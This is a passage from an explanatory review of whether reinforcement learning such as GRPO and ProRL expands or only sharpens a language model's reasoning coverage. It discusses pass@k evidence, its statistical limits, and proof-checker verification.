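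One reply came from *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues. According to Tuyls and colleagues, Liu's team trained for much longer and periodically reset the reference model, and pass@k rose above the base model's on a variety of reasoning tasks. Liu's team had found that the penalty towards a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning. The result fits the theory of resets, but because the team also trained for longer, it doesn't show how much the resets contributed.

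Bansal and colleagues tested whether sharpening comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality math data, and applied GRPO directly to checkpoints from that run. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 rose as well. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone matched supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. When supervised fine-tuning came first, GRPO still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

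The earliest results are fragile. Some training runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the paper reports the runs that improved. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a companion blog post on an earlier version, the early figures come from the best of four runs. In one failed run, pass@32 on GSM8K fell even though the training reward looked nearly identical to that of a successful run.

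On the harder MATH benchmark, GRPO helped less and did not catch up with supervised fine-tuning. A larger pretrained model, with 4 billion parameters, started out better but gained no more from GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy pretraining data to the smaller model increased the gain enough to match supervised fine-tuning. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before training generally had higher pass@k afterwards. We would expect this if coverage limits reinforcement learning, but pass@k before training may also reflect other abilities that help a model learn.

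Bansal and colleagues call a rise in pass@k at large k "expansion", but their largest k is 32. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 50%, pass@32 on that problem goes from 3% to nearly 100%. Yet the base model would have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts. An improvement at k = 32 could therefore come from merely reweighting the base model's responses, and it doesn't refute claims about much larger k. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare responses even rarer.

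Failure at large k is weak evidence too. If 256 attempts at a problem all fail, the success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it could be 1% or one in a billion. Those two cases differ enormously in C_base and in the number of draws training would need.

Success at large k can overstate coverage, because the benchmarks check only the final answer. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem about 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage of answers from coverage of complete responses. A model can have good coverage of answers even when its coverage of complete responses is poor.

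A proof checker removes much of this ambiguity because it checks every step, and learning from one was the motivating case for Foster and colleagues. AI has since proved famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). These proofs don't test the coverage bound unless one knows how likely the base model was to produce them.
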